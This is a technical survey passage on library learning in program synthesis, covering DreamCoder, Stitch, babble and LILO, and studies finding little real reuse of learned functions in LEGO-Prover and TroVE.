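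DreamCoder can evaluate a candidate library without unpacking the programs. It works through the structure and keeps the shortest option at each choice, counting each library function as a single symbol. It also records which expressions are equivalent, so it can combine separate rewrites. For example, one backward step can turn either sum in `(* (+ 1 1) (+ 5 5))` into a call to `double`, but not both. Because DreamCoder records both equivalences, it can still extract `(* (double 1) (double 5))`.

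The structure grows polynomially with program size but exponentially with the number of backward steps, so refactoring takes a lot of computation. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (2022) introduces Stitch, a faster system that recovered DreamCoder's core list functions from a single backward step with less than 2% of the computation.

Running evaluation backwards also misses some equivalences, such as the one between `(+ x 1)` and `(+ 1 x)`, which depends on a property of addition rather than on substitution. The *babble* system adds equations for such equivalences, and they improved compression considerably on DreamCoder's benchmarks for little extra running time.

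### Training the guide on invented tasks

DreamCoder usually has 100 to 200 tasks, too few to train its neural guide well, so it uses its library to make more. It assembles a random program from library functions, runs it on inputs from the real tasks, and treats the results as a new task. Half of the guide's training data comes from these "fantasies" and half from "replays", real tasks that DreamCoder has already solved.

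DreamCoder searches for the most probable program that solves the invented task and trains the guide to predict that program instead of the random one. Random programs often contain clutter such as adding zero, and the same sum can be grouped in many ways. Training on the most probable solution makes the guide favor one form over its equivalents.

The guide outputs a table of probabilities for each function, given the function that calls it and the argument position. It can therefore rule out zero as an argument of addition without ruling it out elsewhere. Ellis and colleagues tested this on programs built from addition, 0 and 1. The guide added zero in 2.5% of samples and grouped sums in the same direction in 97.9%. When they instead trained it to reproduce the full range of solutions, the figures were 31.9% and 55.8%.

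New functions make solutions shorter, so the search is shallower, but they also add options at each step. The guide narrows the search again by assigning a low probability to most of those options.

### What DreamCoder solved

Text editing provides the clearest test of whether a learned library helps with new problems. Given the example of "Alan Turing" becoming "A.T.", the system should write a program that turns "Grace Hopper" into "G.H." Ellis and colleagues trained DreamCoder on 128 automatically generated tasks and tested it on 108 problems from a 2017 program synthesis competition. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, and its average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40.

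Using the competition's limit of an hour and eight CPUs per problem, DreamCoder solved 84.3% of the problems, two more than the best entrant. The competition supplied hand-picked primitives for each problem, but DreamCoder used one learned library for all of them.

For list processing, Ellis and colleagues split 218 problems evenly between training and testing. DreamCoder built about 20 new functions, several of which called others. It learned `filter`, which keeps the elements that meet a condition, then used it to find the largest element of a list, and used that to find the $n$th largest. After six cycles it found the five-call sorting program in under ten minutes. The program collects the $n$th largest element for successive values of $n$.

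DreamCoder began the physics experiment with more general operations (arithmetic and a few list functions such as `map`) and numerical examples of 60 laws and identities from physics cheat sheets. After eight cycles it had solved 93% of them. It first built vector operations such as the inner product, then a general inverse-square law, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force.

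That 93% is from the best of five runs, and Ellis and colleagues give an average of 84.3%. They say they reported the best run because their goal was to find a good library. That is fair, but the spread shows that the same tasks can lead to libraries of different quality. DreamCoder also learned from these same tasks, and the data followed known equations. Finding an unknown law in noisy measurements would be much harder.

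DreamCoder's smallest starting language used primitives from the 1959 version of Lisp, an early programming language. It contained `car`, `cdr`, `cons`, `if`, some arithmetic and comparisons, and `Y` for recursion. With these, DreamCoder solved all 20 of the introductory programming tasks it was given, such as finding the length of a list, in about five days on 64 CPUs. Ellis and colleagues left out the neural guide because they thought the guide would help little with so few tasks.

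The resulting library had 11 functions. DreamCoder first built `fold`, which combines the elements of a list into one result, and then `unfold`, which generates a list from a starting value. It used these two to define the rest, including `map` and `filter`. Computer scientists had already shown that `fold` and `unfold` are, in a precise sense, the basic operations on lists, and DreamCoder arrived at the same pair by compressing its own solutions.

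### Which parts of the system matter

DreamCoder's predecessor, EC2, has a similar three-step loop but no refactoring. It compares the programs as they stand and extracts fragments with gaps in them. Ellis, Morales and colleagues, in *Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction* (2018), removed parts of EC2 and measured the share of held-out tasks that it could still solve:

| Version of EC2 | Lists | Text editing | Curve fitting |
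|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 94% | 74% | 84% |
| No neural guide | 79% | 43% | 75% |
| No neural guide, and only complete expressions can enter the library | 71% | 30% | 62% |
| Neural guide with a fixed library | 35% | 33% | 38% |
| No learning | 37% | 4% | 37% |

On list and curve tasks, a guide with a fixed library did about as well as no learning. Allowing gaps in the extracted fragments added 8 to 13 percentage points, so the kinds of shared patterns a system can recognise matter even before any refactoring.

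DreamCoder's own ablations support the same conclusion. In two domains, drawing pictures with a simulated pen and planning block towers, it solved nearly 100% of held-out tasks. Without either the guide or the library learning, it never got above 60%. In another task, the complete system inferred the pattern `(ddd) ddd-dddd` from five American phone numbers, where `d` is a digit. Without library learning it inferred `.ddd) ddd.dddd`, where a dot allows any character, so the pattern also generated strings such as `m627) 674,0602`.

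Ellis and colleagues also built two "memorize" baselines to test whether compression mattered or whether storing old solutions would be enough. Both add every solution to the library whole, but only one uses the neural guide. None of the alternatives tested, including these two, beat DreamCoder in any of the six domains. A complete solution to one task is rarely a useful part of another, and each stored solution makes the search broader.

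*Forgetting to Learn Logic Programs* (Cropper, 2019) found a related effect in a different kind of program learner. Over more than 10,000 tasks, a system that could delete learned programs did better than both a system that kept them all and one that kept none.

The evidence for refactoring is more mixed. EC2 had already solved 74.1% of the text-editing problems, six fewer than DreamCoder. In the physics experiment, EC2 averaged 81.1% and DreamCoder 84.3%. The difference was much clearer with the 1959 Lisp primitives, where EC2 built 14 functions that were less general than DreamCoder's, never found `fold` or `unfold`, and failed the harder tasks that combine two lists. Refactoring seems to matter most when the shared pattern is a function that takes another function as input, as `map` does.

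Ellis and colleagues also found that deeper libraries, in which functions build on other learned functions, correlated with solving more tasks ($r = 0.79$). Depth and success both increase during training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the ablations.

### What the method needs

DreamCoder replaces a hand-designed vocabulary with three other things that somebody has to supply. One is a starting language that can, in principle, express solutions to all the tasks. This language has often been quite rich. For list processing, Ellis and colleagues included `map`, `fold`, and tests for primes and perfect squares. When they provided much less, DreamCoder needed about a year of CPU time to solve 20 beginners' exercises, and they concluded that learning from such a small starting language is unlikely to be the best route.

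The tasks also have to suit the method. Some must be easy enough to solve in the starting language, or there will be no solutions to compress, and the harder ones must need similar functions. Ellis and colleagues note that a set of easy list problems and hard graph problems wouldn't work, because functions learned from lists don't help with graphs. In the earlier paper on EC2, Ellis and colleagues asked whether assembling a good set of tasks is any easier than designing a language by hand. They expected people to keep designing languages by hand for some time in areas such as text editing, where experts already have a good idea of the right concepts.

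DreamCoder also returns to the same set of tasks over many cycles. A learner that sees tasks one at a time has to decide what to keep before it knows what will be useful. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) addresses this problem.

DreamCoder needs a clear test of success, which can be all-or-nothing or graded. For curve fitting, it adjusts the constants in a formula to fit the data and penalises each constant, so it describes data from $2.3/(x - 2.8)$ with only two constants. Formal proof offers an especially strict test because software can check every step. *VeriBase* (2026) describes DreamProver, which uses a wake-sleep loop to build a library of lemmas, intermediate results that help to prove other theorems.

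### What a language can express and what a search can find

A learned function is an abbreviation for code in the starting language, so any program that uses `map` can be rewritten in that language by replacing `map` with its definition. Library learning therefore never changes which functions the language can express. A universal starting language, such as the 1959 Lisp primitives with `Y` included, can already express every computable function. Library learning can't add something essential that the starting language lacks, so Ellis and colleagues had to include adjustable real-valued constants from the beginning for the curve-fitting tasks.

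Adding functions to the library changes the length of programs, and with it their prior probability and their place in the search. The list-processing library grew from 20 functions to about 40. If all functions were equally probable, doubling their number would multiply the number of five-call programs by $2^5 = 32$. That increase is small compared with the benefit of shortening a sorting program from 32 calls to five. But for a 32-call program that the new functions don't shorten, there are now $2^{32}$, or about four billion, times as many programs of the same length to search. The larger library therefore makes such a program harder to find, although the guide can offset some of this effect.

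People can also fail to find a rule that they are able to express. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023) asked participants to work out how the stripes and spots on an egg changed the length of a stick. The rule was to multiply the length by the number of stripes and subtract the number of spots. Everyone eventually saw the same six examples together, but one group started with the three that involved only stripes, and another saw those three last. In the first group, 37.8% described the full rule, compared with 6% in the other. Both groups could have stated the rule, but those who had already worked out the multiplication could reuse it as a single step.

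DreamCoder's sorting program is short because its library contains "$n$th largest element", a function added because it was useful for other list tasks. The single-layer transformers that Weiss and colleagues trained seem to sort by counting how often each symbol occurs. DreamCoder's language can express that method too, but probably only as a longer program. If mechanism extraction relied on a search that compared only outputs, the search would then favor the shorter $n$th-largest program, even for a network that sorts by counting.

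## How does Stitch decide which code fragment becomes a primitive?

Stitch, the system from *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, takes a collection of finished programs, the *corpus*, and returns a new function plus the same programs rewritten to use it. It doesn't solve tasks itself. To find the function, Stitch builds candidates piece by piece, checking after each piece where the candidate fits in the corpus. It is faster than DreamCoder, which finds shared code by generating an enormous set of refactorings and searching through them.

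### Growing a function from a hole

The paper's running example is a corpus of three small programs:

```
1.  λx.  (+ 3 (* (+ 2 4) 2))
2.  λxs. (map (λx. (+ 3 (* 4 (+ 3 x)))) xs)
3.  λx.  (* 2 (+ 3 (* x (+ 2 1))))
```

Operators come first, so `(+ 2 4)` means 2 + 4. A person comparing the programs would probably notice that each one adds 3 to a product.

Stitch begins with a single *hole*, `??`, which stands for unspecified code. It fills the hole with each operation in the language in turn, which may create new holes, and then fills those. A function that still has holes is a *partial abstraction*, and the places in the corpus where it fits are its *match locations*. The partial abstraction `(+ ?? ??)` fits all six additions in the corpus. Four of them have a 3 in the first position, so `(+ 3 ??)` has four match locations. The more specific `(+ 3 (* ?? ??))` has three. Stitch can then turn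 the last two holes into arguments, which gives the complete function `(+ 3 (* a b))`.

Filling a hole makes a pattern more specific, so the pattern can lose match locations but never gain any. After each step, Stitch only needs to recheck the locations that matched before. If none still match, it can drop the pattern and every pattern that could be made by filling its remaining holes. For example, no program here adds 3 to another sum, so Stitch drops `(+ 3 (+ ?? ??))` immediately.

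### What a function has to save

Stitch scores a complete function $A$ by its *utility*, the amount it removes from the corpus minus the size of its own definition:

$$U(A) = \text{cost}(\text{corpus}) - \text{cost}(\text{corpus rewritten with } A) - \text{cost}(A).$$

In the paper's experiments, each symbol (an operation, number or variable) has a cost of 100, and each λ or application of a function to an argument has a cost of 1. Functions take one argument at a time, so `(+ 2 3)` applies `+` to 2 and then applies the result to 3. The *Cost Metrics* page of Stitch's documentation gives the cost of this expression as 302, for three symbols and two applications.

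With `f` as the name for `(+ 3 (* a b))`, the programs become:

```
1.  λx.  (f (+ 2 4) 2)
2.  λxs. (map (λx. (f 4 (+ 3 x))) xs)
3.  λx.  (* 2 (f x (+ 2 1)))
```

| | Original cost | Cost with `f` |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 707 | 505 |
| Program 2 | 910 | 708 |
| Program 3 | 909 | 707 |
| Definition of `f` | – | 504 |
| Total | 2,526 | 2,424 |

Rewriting saves 606, but the definition costs 504, so `f` has a utility of 102, about the price of one symbol.

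The simpler function `(+ 3 a)` does equally well. It saves only 101 per use, but it fits in four places because the second program adds 3 twice. It therefore saves 404 in total, and its definition adds 302, so the net saving is also 102.

`(+ 3)` is better than either function under these weights. Since `+` takes its arguments one at a time, `(+ 3)` is already a complete expression that means "add 3". It does the same job as `(+ 3 a)` in the same four places, but its definition doesn't mention an argument and has a size of only 201. Its utility is 203, twice that of the other two.

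The ranking changes if argument variables such as `a` and `b` cost nothing inside a definition:

| Function | Places | Saved by rewriting | Utility if argument variables cost 100 | Utility if they are free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(+ 3 (* a b))` | 3 | 606 | 102 | 302 |
| `(+ 3 a)` | 4 | 404 | 102 | 202 |
| `(+ 3)` | 4 | 404 | 203 | 203 |

The paper presents `(+ 3 (* a b))` as the best function for this corpus, and the released software returns it for the same three programs in Stitch's *Tutorial*. A sample printout there suggests that this is because the software gives argument variables a cost of zero. In that example, rewriting lowers the cost of the corpus by 202 and the utility is 200, so the definition must have cost 2. Its body has two applications and three argument variables, so the applications alone seem to account for that cost.

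The two candidates tie when an argument variable has a weight of 49.5. Below that weight, Stitch learns "add 3 to a product", and above it, Stitch learns "add 3". Users can set the weight, and the programs give no reason to prefer one value over another, so an arbitrary setting can decide which concept enters the library. The effect is largest in a tiny corpus like this one. In a large corpus, a good function may reduce the total size by far more than its definition adds, so the weight of a few variables in the definition matters less.

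Stitch also has to handle overlapping matches. The pattern `(not (not a))` fits `(not (not (not x)))` in two places, but rewriting one match removes the other. Stitch finds the best combination of rewrites in a single pass by working upwards from the smallest expressions and comparing the savings with and without a rewrite at each point.

### Discarding whole branches

Even a short function can grow in a vast number of ways, so Stitch needs a way to reject a partial abstraction without completing it. It computes an upper bound on the utility of anything that could grow from the partial abstraction. A rewrite can't save more than the entire cost of the code it replaces, so the bound is the total cost of the code at all the match locations:

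$$\bar{U}(A_{??}) = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{matches}(A_{??})} \text{cost}(e).$$

If Stitch has already found a complete function with a higher utility than this, it discards the whole branch.

| Partial abstraction | Match locations | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| `(+ ?? ??)` | 6 | 3,024 |
| `(+ 3 ??)` | 4 | 2,420 |
| `(+ 3 (* ?? ??))` | 3 | 2,118 |
| `(+ 2 ??)` | 2 | 604 |

The bound is crude. The first figure exceeds the cost of the entire corpus, because some additions lie inside others and the sum counts them twice. The bound for `(+ 2 ??)` is 604, so Stitch has to examine that branch even though no function in it saves anything. But the bound is never too low, so Stitch never discards the best function because of it, and it works much better on large corpora. If the best function so far saves 10,000, Stitch can discard any fragment whose matches cost 4,000 in total. In tests on eight large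 datasets, Stitch had to examine 12 to 208 times as many candidates without the bound.

Another rule removes unnecessary arguments. The pattern `(+ c (* a b))` fits three places in the example corpus, and `c` is 3 in all of them, so Stitch keeps only the version with 3 built in. Without this rule, the search exceeded its 50-gigabyte memory limit on five of the eight datasets. In rare cases the rule can discard a function that is slightly better than the one Stitch returns, but this never changed the result in preliminary tests.

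These shortcuts won't make every search fast. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* proves that finding the single most useful function is NP-complete even for a simplified kind of program, so the worst cases are probably intractable. But Stitch can stop early and return the best function it has found so far. It explores the branches with the highest bounds first, and it reached its final answer within the first 1% of the search on three of the eight datasets and within the first 10% on all but one.

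### One function per round

To build a library, Stitch repeats this process. After finding a function, it rewrites the corpus, treats the function as a new primitive, and starts again with a single hole. Later functions can therefore call earlier ones. For example, three rounds on a dataset of technical drawings produced functions for a regular polygon of any size and number of sides, a ring of copies of any shape, and a circle of adjustable size.

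In each round, Stitch looks for the function that saves the most at that moment, so an early choice can block a better combination. In the three-program corpus, suppose argument variables cost 100 and the first round adds `(+ 3)` to the library under the name `g`. The second round could still express "add 3 to a product" as `(g (* a b))`, but this function would save 303 and cost 403 to define, so Stitch would reject it. If argument variables cost 0, Stitch finds a function for "add 3 to a product" in the first round.

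### Speed and compression

The researchers reran Stitch and DreamCoder on the programs DreamCoder had written while learning in five domains, including list processing, text editing and physics. Both systems added the same number of functions each time. Stitch took tens of milliseconds per function on one processor core, while DreamCoder took 1,000 to 10,000 times as long on eight. Stitch also used less than a hundredth of the memory.

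Stitch's libraries compressed the programs at least as well as DreamCoder's in four of the five domains. In the fifth, list processing, Stitch usually did better but sometimes did worse, because it can't create functions like `map` that take another function as input unless the programs already have the right form. The comparison slightly favors Stitch because it measures program size the way Stitch does, whereas DreamCoder normally weights each primitive by its learned probability.

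The larger test used eight datasets of graphics programs, four for technical drawings and four for building towers out of blocks. Each contained 250 programs with an average length of 76 to 189 symbols. DreamCoder couldn't find a single function in any of them, even with hours of computation and 256 gigabytes of memory. Stitch learned up to ten functions from 80% of each dataset, and the researchers measured how much these functions compressed the other 20%:

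| Dataset | Compression of training programs | Compression of held-out programs | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuts and bolts | 12.00× | 11.57× | 0.24 |
| Houses | 8.92× | 8.85× | 15.54 |
| Furniture | 4.95× | 4.85× | 2.83 |
| Vehicles | 4.28× | 4.14× | 1.52 |
| Gadgets | 4.03× | 3.91× | 1.83 |
| Bridges | 4.36× | 3.78× | 17.58 |
| Cities | 3.15× | 3.06× | 50.74 |
| Castles | 2.57× | 2.55× | 77.26 |

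These times come from the paper's detailed results. Its summary of the same experiment gives a slightly different range, 0.19 to 60.16 seconds.

Compression drops only slightly on the held-out programs, so the functions aren't just memorised pieces of the training set. However, the datasets suit methods like Stitch unusually well. Their creators deliberately gave the programs a hierarchical structure, and *babble* suggests that a computer generated at least one of the datasets from human-designed functions, such as "scaled polygon". If so, Stitch partly recovered an existing library, and a corpus written without one would probably compress less.

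High compression also doesn't guarantee that a function will be useful for anything else. In *Twitch*, Axelrod, Johansson and Smallbone (2026) provide some evidence that such functions can be useful. They ran Stitch on proofs by an automated theorem prover, in a branch of logic whose only operation, $f(x, y)$, means "not both $x$ and $y$". Stitch picked out $f(x, x)$, which means "not $x$", and a longer expression that means "$x$ and $y$". It found both by counting repetitions, without any information about what $f$ meant. When the prover favored expressions containing $f(x, x)$, its time on one theorem fell from about 250 seconds to 130. Adding "not" as a new definition reduced the time to about 10 seconds, but adding more than a few such definitions enlarged the search and slowed the prover down. Across a standard collection of problems, fragments found by Stitch helped the prover solve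 12 problems with the highest possible difficulty rating.

Stitch and DreamCoder only compress programs they already have, whereas people seem to choose what to save by trying to anticipate what they will need later. This is the conclusion of *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, in which 60 participants built geometric patterns from simple shapes and could store any intermediate result for reuse. For half of them, the patterns came in groups of four that shared a hidden component, and none of the four was a simple extension of another. The components that people stored reflected this structure in a way that compressing past solutions couldn't explain.

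### The same function spelled differently

Stitch compares programs as written, without accounting for what the operations mean. Suppose a corpus contains `(* 2 8)`, `(* 7 2)` and a bit shift that doubles 3. All three double a number, but Stitch doesn't find the shared function because the first two have the 2 in different positions and the third has no multiplication. *AbstractBeam* (Zenkner, Dierkes and colleagues, 2024), which builds Stitch into a program-writing system, describes this as trading some compression for speed. Converting every program to a standard form first would help, but the paper notes that the number of rules to apply can quickly become impractical.

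As a compromise, the Stitch paper proposes generating a few refactorings of each program and running Stitch on those. It tests this with DreamCoder's version spaces. Of DreamCoder's five core list functions, a slower Python version of Stitch found three without refactoring and four with one refactoring step. It found all five only when it also used DreamCoder's probabilities to rank the candidates. DreamCoder itself needed four refactoring steps to find all five.

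This prototype still wouldn't recognise the three doublings because, like DreamCoder, it doesn't apply the rules of arithmetic. It also loses Stitch's guarantee of finding the best function, because the utility it computes is only approximate when a function matches more than one place in a program.

### Adding equations with babble

The *babble* system, which a separate group developed at the same time as Stitch, takes a list of equations as an extra input. It stores the corpus in an *equivalence graph*, or e-graph, which groups expressions that are equal according to those equations. Applying an equation adds an expression to a group without removing the old one, so *babble* doesn't have to choose the most useful form in advance.

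For example, the expressions 2 + 1 and 1 + 3 have no useful pattern in common as written. The equation $x + y = y + x$ lets *babble* add 3 + 1 to the group of expressions equivalent to 1 + 3. *babble* then compares the two expressions' groups using *anti-unification*, which keeps what two expressions share and puts a variable wherever they differ. Comparing 2 + 1 with 3 + 1 gives $X + 1$, the function that adds 1. After collecting such patterns from the whole corpus, *babble* searches for the set of functions that minimizes the combined size of the programs and function definitions.

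More surprisingly, tidying the code can make the learned library worse. In one example, the code for three drawings made of polygons has a size of 208, and some of the hexagons include a pointless instruction to scale the shape by 1. A purely syntactic method can reduce this code to 72 by learning a function for polygons of any size. Removing the pointless instructions shrinks the starting code to 196, but the hexagon code no longer matches the code for scaled polygons elsewhere in the drawings. The method now learns a function only for polygons of a fixed size, which reduces the code to 81. Given the single equation "any figure equals itself scaled by 1", *babble* reduces the tidied code to 72 as well.

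The equations also helped on the four datasets of technical drawings that Stitch used. They raised *babble*'s compression ratio from 9.2 to 10.9 for nuts and bolts and from 5.3 to 7.1 for gadgets, with smaller gains on the other two. They also reduced the running time slightly on two of the four, because merging equal expressions can leave fewer groups to compare.

*babble* is about 10 to 100 times faster than DreamCoder, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 times for Stitch. It can choose several functions together, which avoids some of the problems with picking one per round, but it keeps only the most promising combinations while searching and may miss the best one. It also recognises only the equivalences that follow from equations experts have to supply. The researchers wrote 7 to 17 for each dataset that used them.

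*Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (Regehr, Briles and colleagues, 2026) uses equivalence graphs to decide which mathematical functions are worth giving a specially optimised implementation. In a library of map projections, the system found that $\log\frac{1+x}{1-x}$ and $\log\frac{1-x}{1+x}$ can share one function, since replacing $x$ with $-x$ turns either into the other. It ranks candidates by how much they would improve speed and accuracy, and doesn't use compression. It therefore skips expressions like $e \sin\phi$, which computers already calculate accurately enough. In one calculation, implementing two of the suggested functions raised accuracy from 56.0% to 93.5%.

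These systems all start from finished programs or formulas, but Ren, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Library learning with e-graphs on jazz harmony*, started from chord sequences, where the program behind each piece is unknown. Each program is an analysis that combines neighbouring chords into larger units, and a sequence of ten chords has up to 4,862 such groupings. Ren and colleagues adapted *babble* to store all the valid analyses in one equivalence graph and to choose the library and the analyses together. The adapted system can therefore choose an analysis that reuses patterns from other pieces over one that is just as short on its own.

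## What do language models add to library learning, and are the libraries reused?

Stitch needs finished programs to compress, and it gives the functions it finds names like `fn_42`. LILO (Grand et al., 2023) uses language models to write the programs and give the functions better names, and leaves the compression to Stitch. Other systems from the same period had a language model build the library as well as write the programs, and their designers reported higher accuracy. Other researchers later examined two of these systems and found almost no cases in which two solutions shared a learned function.

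### How "vowel" becomes a primitive

LILO starts with a small programming language and a set of tasks, each with a one-line description. In string editing, one of its three domains, a typical task is "if there is a consonant, add s after it".

Each cycle begins with a language model, OpenAI's Codex. Its prompt lists the functions in the library, shows 20 to 40 solved tasks with their programs, and ends with the description of an unsolved task. Codex writes up to 16 programs, and LILO runs them to see which ones give the right outputs. The starting language has no symbol for vowels, but Codex learned from its training data what a vowel is, so it can write out the pattern:

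```
(or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))
```

A search without this knowledge might have to try $26^5$, or about 12 million, combinations of five letters.

An enumerative search guided by a neural network, as in DreamCoder, then looks for programs that Codex missed. Stitch compresses all the solutions. The vowel pattern occurs in many of them, so Stitch turns it into a function, `fn_42`. By the Stitch paper's measure of program size, the pattern has size 908 and a call to `fn_42` has size 100, so defining the function reduces the total size if the pattern is used at least twice. LILO rebuilds the library from the starting language in every cycle, which lets it drop functions that looked useful only early on.

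Finally, another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, names and describes each function, given its code and up to ten programs that call it. It renamed `fn_42` to `vowel_regex` ("regex" is short for regular expression, a notation for text patterns) and described it as matching any vowel. The model names the functions in order, so later names can build on earlier ones. A consonant is then written as `(not vowel_regex)`, and a function containing that expression became `replace_consonant_with_substring`. The next cycle's prompts include the new names and descriptions.

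### How much the library contributes

Grand and colleagues tested LILO on string editing, questions about simple scenes, and drawing. Their version of DreamCoder also used the task descriptions and compressed its programs with Stitch. The table gives the average percentage of test tasks solved over three runs:

| | String editing | Scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | 43.93 | 94.50 | 28.53 |
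| Language model alone | 76.13 | 88.67 | 32.13 |
| Language model and enumerative search, no library | 76.60 | 96.44 | 37.84 |
| Language model with unnamed Stitch functions | 53.20 | 85.76 | 21.02 |
| Language model with named Stitch functions | 62.93 | 88.03 | 21.02 |
| LILO (both searches, Stitch and names) | 77.07 | 96.76 | 48.95 |

LILO has the highest average in every domain, but on string editing and scenes, the language model and the enumerative search do almost as well without a library. On drawing, LILO leads by 11 points, but three runs are too few to be confident about the size of that lead, because LILO's results had a standard deviation of 22 points and its best run solved 73.87%.

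Adding compression without descriptive function names made the language model perform worse in all three domains. Grand and colleagues report a drop of 30.60 points on string editing, but that compares the best runs, and the averages differ by 22.93 points. Codex had trouble using functions like `fn_42` in the right places, probably because such names don't describe what the functions do. Adding descriptive names recovered about ten points on string editing, which still left the score 13 points below the language model alone. On drawing, the names made no difference on average.

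Another experiment gives much better evidence that the libraries themselves help. Grand and colleagues froze each system's final library and gave it to an enumerative search that had no access to the task descriptions. With the starting language, the search solved 22.00% of string-editing tasks and 0.90% of drawing tasks. With DreamCoder's library it solved 41.60% and 30.63%, and with LILO's it solved 64.27% and 41.14%. The search can't benefit from readable names or from knowing English, so the improvement must come from the library functions.

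The library therefore seems to help most when the proposer has little prior knowledge. Codex could already write out the vowel pattern whenever a description mentioned vowels, so it gained little from a shorter way to write it. Current models are several generations newer and would probably need the library even less on tasks like these.

Codex depends heavily on the descriptions, however. Its prompt includes neither input-output examples for the new task nor the picture to be drawn. The main experiments used descriptions that a computer generated from templates. When people wrote the descriptions, the language model alone solved only 8.11% of drawing tasks, compared with 30.03% for LILO and 25.23% for DreamCoder. One person described a snowflake drawing as "boomerang". A component of a neural network doesn't come with a description of what it does, so someone using LILO for mechanism extraction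 would have to supply one or change the prompt to work from examples.

### Names that don't match the code

With the new names, LILO's solution to "if there is a consonant, add s after it" reads as follows (slightly simplified):

```
(replace_substring_if_match 's' (not vowel_regex) word)
```

The function's name is misleading because a reader would expect it to replace each consonant with an s, turning "cat" into "sas". It keeps each consonant and adds an s after it, which gives "csats", as the task requires.

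Another description in the string-editing library wrongly states that the function `append_reverse_cdr` reverses the order of most of its input. LILO uses this function to replace the last letter of a word, and the other letters have to stay in order. GPT-3.5 Turbo probably made this mistake because the function calls a primitive named `regex_reverse_cdr`.

In the drawing library, Grand and colleagues found that the model sometimes repeats a statement that is true of one function when it describes another, which can spread errors. The model correctly said that something increases with each pass through a loop in an earlier function. The same idea was ambiguous in the description of a snowflake function and false for `double_length_loop_move_rotate`, which is described as doubling the length of the pen's movement each time. Its code draws an ordinary polygon whose sides are all two units long.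 Two snowflake functions have identical descriptions, although one draws arms with sides twice as long as the other's.

LILO runs every program but doesn't test the descriptions. Even a task's own description can differ from what the accepted program does. For "if the word ends with a consonant, replace that with n a", LILO accepted a program that only checks whether the last letter is e. The program would treat "sofa" as ending in a consonant, and it presumably passed because none of the task's examples ended in a vowel other than e.

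People will read the name of an extracted function and not the code underneath, so a program that matches a network perfectly could still give them a false idea of what the network does. A readable label therefore needs its own check. One option is to give someone only the description, ask them to predict the function's output on new inputs, and compare their predictions with what the code returns.

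### Direct reuse in two mathematical systems

A library is useful only if later solutions reuse what earlier ones added. *Direct reuse* means another solution calls or copies a stored function or lemma unchanged, such as when a second program calls `vowel_regex`. *Soft reuse* means another solution adapts the function or lemma, for example by copying the vowel pattern and changing the u to a y. A function that appears in only one solution counts as used but not reused.

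*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) looked for direct reuse in two systems, LEGO-Prover and TroVE. LEGO-Prover turns informal mathematical proofs into formal ones that the program Isabelle can check. Some of its processes write proofs, while others prove new lemmas and try to generalise old ones for a shared library. TroVE answers competition mathematics questions by writing Python. For each question, a language model writes five programs without the library, five that define a new helper function, and five that can call functions from the library. TroVE then takes the most common answer.

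LEGO-Prover learned more than 20,000 lemmas. The published logs cover its final attempts at the problems it solved. In these logs, only 1,233 of the lemmas appeared in a prompt, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE's final libraries contained 15 functions. Across 3,201 questions, correct solutions reused `is_prime` twice and `is_perfect_square` once.

Both systems had nevertheless beaten their baselines, and their designers took this as evidence that the libraries worked. Higher accuracy can't show that, because accuracy also depends on the model, which may be strong enough to solve a problem while ignoring a useless library, or too weak to solve it even with an excellent one. LEGO-Prover also raises accuracy by retrying failed lemmas using feedback from Isabelle, and TroVE does so by taking a vote among many attempts.

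To separate these effects, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave each LEGO-Prover problem its own library, so nothing could pass from one problem to another. On a sample of 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the original. They also tested a version of TroVE that couldn't call library functions but still wrote 15 programs per question. It did better than the original on three of the four subjects tested, and two of these differences were statistically significant.

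They acknowledge that they studied only two systems and that the LEGO-Prover sample was small. They also suspect that the mathematics questions need little shared code beyond what Python's standard libraries provide. If so, TroVE might still learn useful functions from a more repetitive set of tasks.

A follow-up attributes TroVE's original advantage to its having more attempts than the baseline. The TroVE paper reported 20% accuracy, compared with 12% for a baseline without a library. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) found that the baseline's score was about what the model gets from a single attempt. When the baseline was given 15 attempts, the same number as TroVE, it reached 24%, against 22% for TroVE. Fixing a bug in how TroVE chose its final answer raised its score to 25%, but the one-point lead wasn't significant. The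 re-evaluation used the same seven-billion-parameter model as the original paper, so it doesn't show what a current model would do with TroVE's library.

### Did LEGO-Prover adapt its lemmas?

LEGO-Prover's designers had already offered a defence against the finding on direct reuse. They wrote that many lemmas can't be reused directly but are helpful as reference examples, which is a claim about soft reuse. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested it by measuring how much of each lemma survives in a proof:

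$$\text{soft-use score} = \frac{\text{lemma tokens that appear in the proof in the same order}}{\text{all tokens in the lemma}}$$

The proof can contain any amount of other material. By this measure, a program that copied the vowel pattern but changed the u to a y would keep eight of its nine tokens and score 89%.

The language models used the lemmas in their prompts. GPT-4o-mini copied a lemma word for word in 13 of its 189 successful proofs, and the proofs resembled the lemmas in the prompt more closely than they resembled other lemmas from the same library. This difference disappeared when the researchers counted only lemmas that resembled parts of at least two proofs. None of the models tested (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3-mini) copied the same lemma into more than one proof. The lemmas were probably too specific to help with more than one problem.

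They also compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler system that has no library. An attempt by LEGO-Prover costs about six times as much, or 14 times as much with o3-mini. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

| Model and share of the test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
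| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0 | 29.2 | 22.2 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

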